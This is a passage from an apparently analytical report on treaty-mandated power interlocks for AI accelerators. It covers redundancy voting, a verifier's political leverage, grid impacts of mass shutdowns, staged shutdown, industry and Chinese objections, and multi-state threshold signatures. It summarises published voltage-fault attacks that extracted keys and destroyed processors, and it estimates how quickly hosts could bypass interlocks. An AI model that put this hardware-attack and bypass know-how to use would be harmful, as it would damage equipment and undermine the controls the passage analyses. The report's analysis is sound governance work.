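Letting either of two modules consent is cheaper and more reliable than a two-of-three vote, but the host then has to trick only one module instead of two. Voting has this advantage only if the modules differ, since a flaw shared by all three would let the host trick them all. Three designs from three makers would be safer, but both sides would have to audit all of them. Voting also doesn't stop a host from bypassing the switch or imitating the result of the vote.

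The fleet would need 30,000 modules instead of 10,000, and one would fail every 33 hours, though each failure would require a repair without causing a stoppage. The circuit that counts the votes must not become a new weak point. A designer could avoid a separate counting circuit by building the vote from six power switches in three parallel branches, one for each pair of modules. Each branch has two switches in series, so current flows if both modules in any pair authorize power. These switches would take up space inside the enclosure.

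Voting is especially useful when nobody can open the enclosure for repairs. Over three years without replacements, single modules would shut down about 260 of the 10,000 accelerators. Voting would reduce that to about 20.

All these figures assume that modules fail independently. A software bug or an outage at the verifier could stop all three modules on every accelerator at once. Ansari sees a similar trade-off in on-chip designs, where putting enforcement in one enclosed processor makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Separate communication links and leases long enough to outlast most outages would help.

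### Damage to the chip

A module that can set the chip's voltage could do more than stop the chip from working. Two experiments by researchers at the University of Birmingham show what an attacker who controls a voltage regulator can do to a processor.

*VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) describes a device, built for about $30, that was wired to the link between an Intel processor and its voltage regulator. The link had no authentication, so the device could send its own voltage commands. It briefly lowered the voltage, which made the processor miscalculate. In one test with fixed settings, errors appeared in 53 of 60 runs. The researchers used such errors to extract secret keys from SGX, a protected part of the processor meant to keep data safe even from the server's operator. Intel replied that SGX wasn't designed to resist someone opening the case and tampering with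 the hardware. The makers of a verification module couldn't give that answer, because the module is itself outside hardware attached to the board.

Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, attacked a Supermicro server without physical access. They assumed an attacker with administrator rights, and reached the voltage regulator through the small processor that lets operators manage the server remotely. Two pulses of about 2.84 volts, each lasting about a millisecond, permanently destroyed the server's Intel Xeon, which was rated for 0.55 to 1.52 volts. They destroyed a second processor the same way, then stopped because of the expense and waste. They also lowered the voltage in 253 automated tests over nine hours. Errors occurred in 194 of the tests, and 66 of those revealed a secret key.

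Neither experiment involved an AI accelerator, and two dead processors are too few to estimate a failure rate. The danger probably applies to accelerators too, since they also run at about 1 volt and can have regulators that accept commands over PMBus. Chen and Oswald warn that plug-in devices such as graphics cards may share a bus with the regulator, and that one with compromised firmware could launch the same attack. A compromised verification module on that bus could do the same. Low voltage might do the host more harm than high voltage, because a dead chip is obvious, whereas small errors could spoil weeks of training before anyone noticed.

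Some manufacturers have since closed these routes. Supermicro's next generation of boards, which it designed before it learned of PMFault, checks the signature on management firmware and filters commands to the regulator. Chen and Oswald found that their attack no longer worked on one of these boards. The planned PMBus authentication would add another barrier, but Chen and colleagues point out that it would not stop someone who can replace the regulator. Chen and Oswald argue that firmware checks alone are not enough, because attackers may find another way onto the bus, and they recommend regulators with a hard-wired voltage limit.

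To protect the host, the module should control a switch, not the voltage setting. A switch in the 54-volt supply either passes on the voltage it receives, less a small loss, or passes nothing. An enable pin can likewise only turn power on or off. Neither can raise the core rail above its normal setting. A PMBus connection is riskier, even if the regulator accepts only the on/off command from the module, because that command also selects which of several voltage values the regulator uses. The regulator would therefore also need a hard-wired maximum voltage. If the module has to measure the core rail, it could use its own sensor instead of a connection that can send commands to the regulator.

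A switch can still cause trouble. Chen and Oswald commanded the regulator on a board from another manufacturer, ASRock, to turn off. Restarting the server remotely put it into an endless loop, and someone had to disconnect the power by hand to recover it. The hardware survived, but doing this for thousands of servers would take a long time. A hostile module might also wear out components by switching an accelerator on and off repeatedly. A simple timer outside the module's control could prevent this by keeping the power off for at least a minute each time.

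A tamper-responsive enclosure breaks this rule because it must be able to destroy the accelerator. The host would want the destructive circuit to have no connection to the circuit that receives messages, so that a cut mesh could trigger the destruction but an order from the verifier could not.

### Shutting down a rival's data centres

Even if the switch itself is harmless, it gives the verifier leverage. During a dispute over something else, such as trade, the verifier could idle every interlocked accelerator in a rival country by refusing all renewals. At the B200's price of about $52,000, a fleet of 1.25 million accelerators would be worth $65 billion. At 12 megawatts per 10,000 accelerators, as in the earlier example, the fleet would draw about 1,500 megawatts, and losing that much demand at once would affect the electricity grid.

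This happened by accident on 10 July 2024, when lightning-protection equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grids, investigated. According to its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, automatic attempts to reconnect the line contributed to six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. The data centres' own controls moved them to backup power; the utility's equipment disconnected none of them. About 1,260 megawatts left at the third dip, mostly because some sites leave the grid after three dips in a minute. That load stayed off the grid for hours.

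When demand disappears, power stations briefly produce more than customers use, which raises the grid's frequency. Voltage also rises, because the lines carry less power. In Virginia, the frequency reached 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to return to 60. The voltage peaked 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to bring it down. Neither rise endangered the grid, but NERC warned that grid companies had traditionally planned for sudden losses of generation, not for losses of demand on this scale.

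In a larger event on 22 July 2026, PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, lost about 3,800 megawatts of load, nearly 4% of the total at the time. The first data centres to disconnect pushed up the voltage, which made others disconnect too. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. An interlock shutdown could set off a similar chain among data centres that have no interlocks. Power Magazine notes that generators already at minimum output can't reduce it further. A sudden loss of load would therefore presumably be more dangerous on a night of low demand, and a hostile verifier could time a shutdown for such a night.

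Grid companies are starting to prepare for sudden losses of large loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from May, asks planners to find out how quickly each data centre can raise or lower its demand and which events could make many data centres drop out together. Companies had to report their progress, but the actions are not mandatory. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline from the same month, warns that these events can develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. In July 2026, a federal regulator ordered NERC to submit its first binding standards by the end of the year. PJM expects the rules on staying connected through disturbances to follow in 2027.

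If a country accepted interlocks, its grid planners would need to add a refusal of consent to their list of such events. The loss would be the whole interlocked fleet, and the grid companies could not control the cause.

### Staged shutdown

A staged shutdown would avoid the sudden loss of demand. If a 1,500-megawatt fleet stopped over half an hour, demand would fall by an average of 50 megawatts per minute, giving power stations more time to reduce their output.

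Leases can create these stages without extra equipment. If modules renew at random times, their leases end at times spread over one renewal interval. With 24-hour leases renewed every 6 hours, a refusal to renew would reduce demand by about 4 megawatts per minute. With 10-minute leases renewed every 2 minutes, demand would fall by 750 megawatts per minute. Short leases, which suit a verifier worried about a sudden breakout, therefore strain the grid most. A designer who wanted short leases could make each module wait for a different, fixed time before opening its switch. The wait should also apply to emergency stop orders, so that the verifier can't skip it.

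Large training jobs complicate this, because a whole job's power use can fall almost at once when a few of its accelerators stop. It would be better for all of a job's leases to end together, and for different jobs to end at different times. For a single job that draws hundreds of megawatts, the host would have to slow the accelerators gradually during the warning period. Restarting needs similar care. NERC considers how fast large loads reconnect just as critical as how fast power stations change their output.

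Staging protects the grid but does little to protect the host from political pressure. The host's main defence is to bypass the interlocks. On the earlier estimate, 100 technicians could do this to 10,000 accelerators in two and a half weeks if an enable wire were exposed. A verifier could therefore threaten a shutdown only for a limited time, and carrying out the threat would probably destroy the agreement. A better enclosure would make cheating harder, but it would also let the verifier keep up the pressure for longer.

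### Objections from Nvidia and China

Nvidia opposes remote disabling, though it does not object to optional software features that the user controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack and would damage trust in American technology. The main precedent it cites is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the data. Researchers found flaws that could let outsiders tamper with the system.

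Some of this criticism doesn't apply to a treaty interlock. Nvidia largely argues against controls that work without the owner's knowledge and consent, whereas the host would have agreed to this one and helped to audit it. An external power switch needs no hidden function in the chip, and unlike the Clipper Chip, it gives nobody access to data. But the warning about a single point of attack does apply, because someone who disabled the verifier's signing system could stop the whole fleet once its leases ran out. Nvidia also lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of its GPUs, so an agreement might need to exempt some chips.

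Chinese officials have raised the same possibility from the buyer's side. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American proposals for location tracking and claims that remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A jointly audited module would partly answer China's concern, because Chinese engineers could check what it did, but a foreign verifier could still refuse consent for political reasons.

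American lawmakers have so far paid more attention to locating chips than to disabling them. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. Periodic on-site audits could be enough under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). In November, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of its annual defence legislation.

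Nvidia's industry association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia has since gone further in public and will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Accepting tracking is a much smaller step than accepting an interlock, since a tracked chip keeps working.

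Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. The companies would operate the switches themselves, on orders from their own government, so the bill would give no foreign government any control. A limited search of news from late 2026 found no law in force on disabling chips remotely, and no announced talks between countries about it.

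### Consent from several states

Sharing the decision among several states would address coercion more directly. Ansari describes a proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine limits on computation with offline licensing and chip registries. Such a system needs a rule for who can use the button, and a threshold signature scheme can enforce one. In this scheme, n parties each hold part of a signing key, and any k of them can produce a valid signature together. The module still checks a single signature, so its hardware could stay the same. At least n − k + 1 parties have to refuse to sign to stop the accelerators.

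The table shows three rules for five states. The last column assumes that each state's signing office is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Who can authorise | Who can stop the accelerators | Time per year when renewal is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | Any state | All five together | Almost none |
| Three of five | Any three states | Any three states | About 5 minutes |
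| Five of five | All five together | Any state | About 18 days |

Requiring all five signatures would let any one state shut down the fleet, while requiring only one would let a single ally of the host keep the fleet running. Requiring three avoids both problems, but the host's position would still depend on its allies. A host with one share of the key and two loyal allies could authorise its own accelerators indefinitely. If it had no allies, any three of the other four states could stop its accelerators by refusing to sign.

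An agreement between two rivals has fewer options. If both have to sign, each can stop the other's accelerators, and the fear of retaliation may discourage abuse. This deterrent works best when the two fleets are about equally valuable, because a state with few accelerators has less to lose from a mutual shutdown. The rivals could add a neutral third party and require two of three signatures, but the neutral party would then decide every dispute between them, and both would have a strong reason to pressure it.
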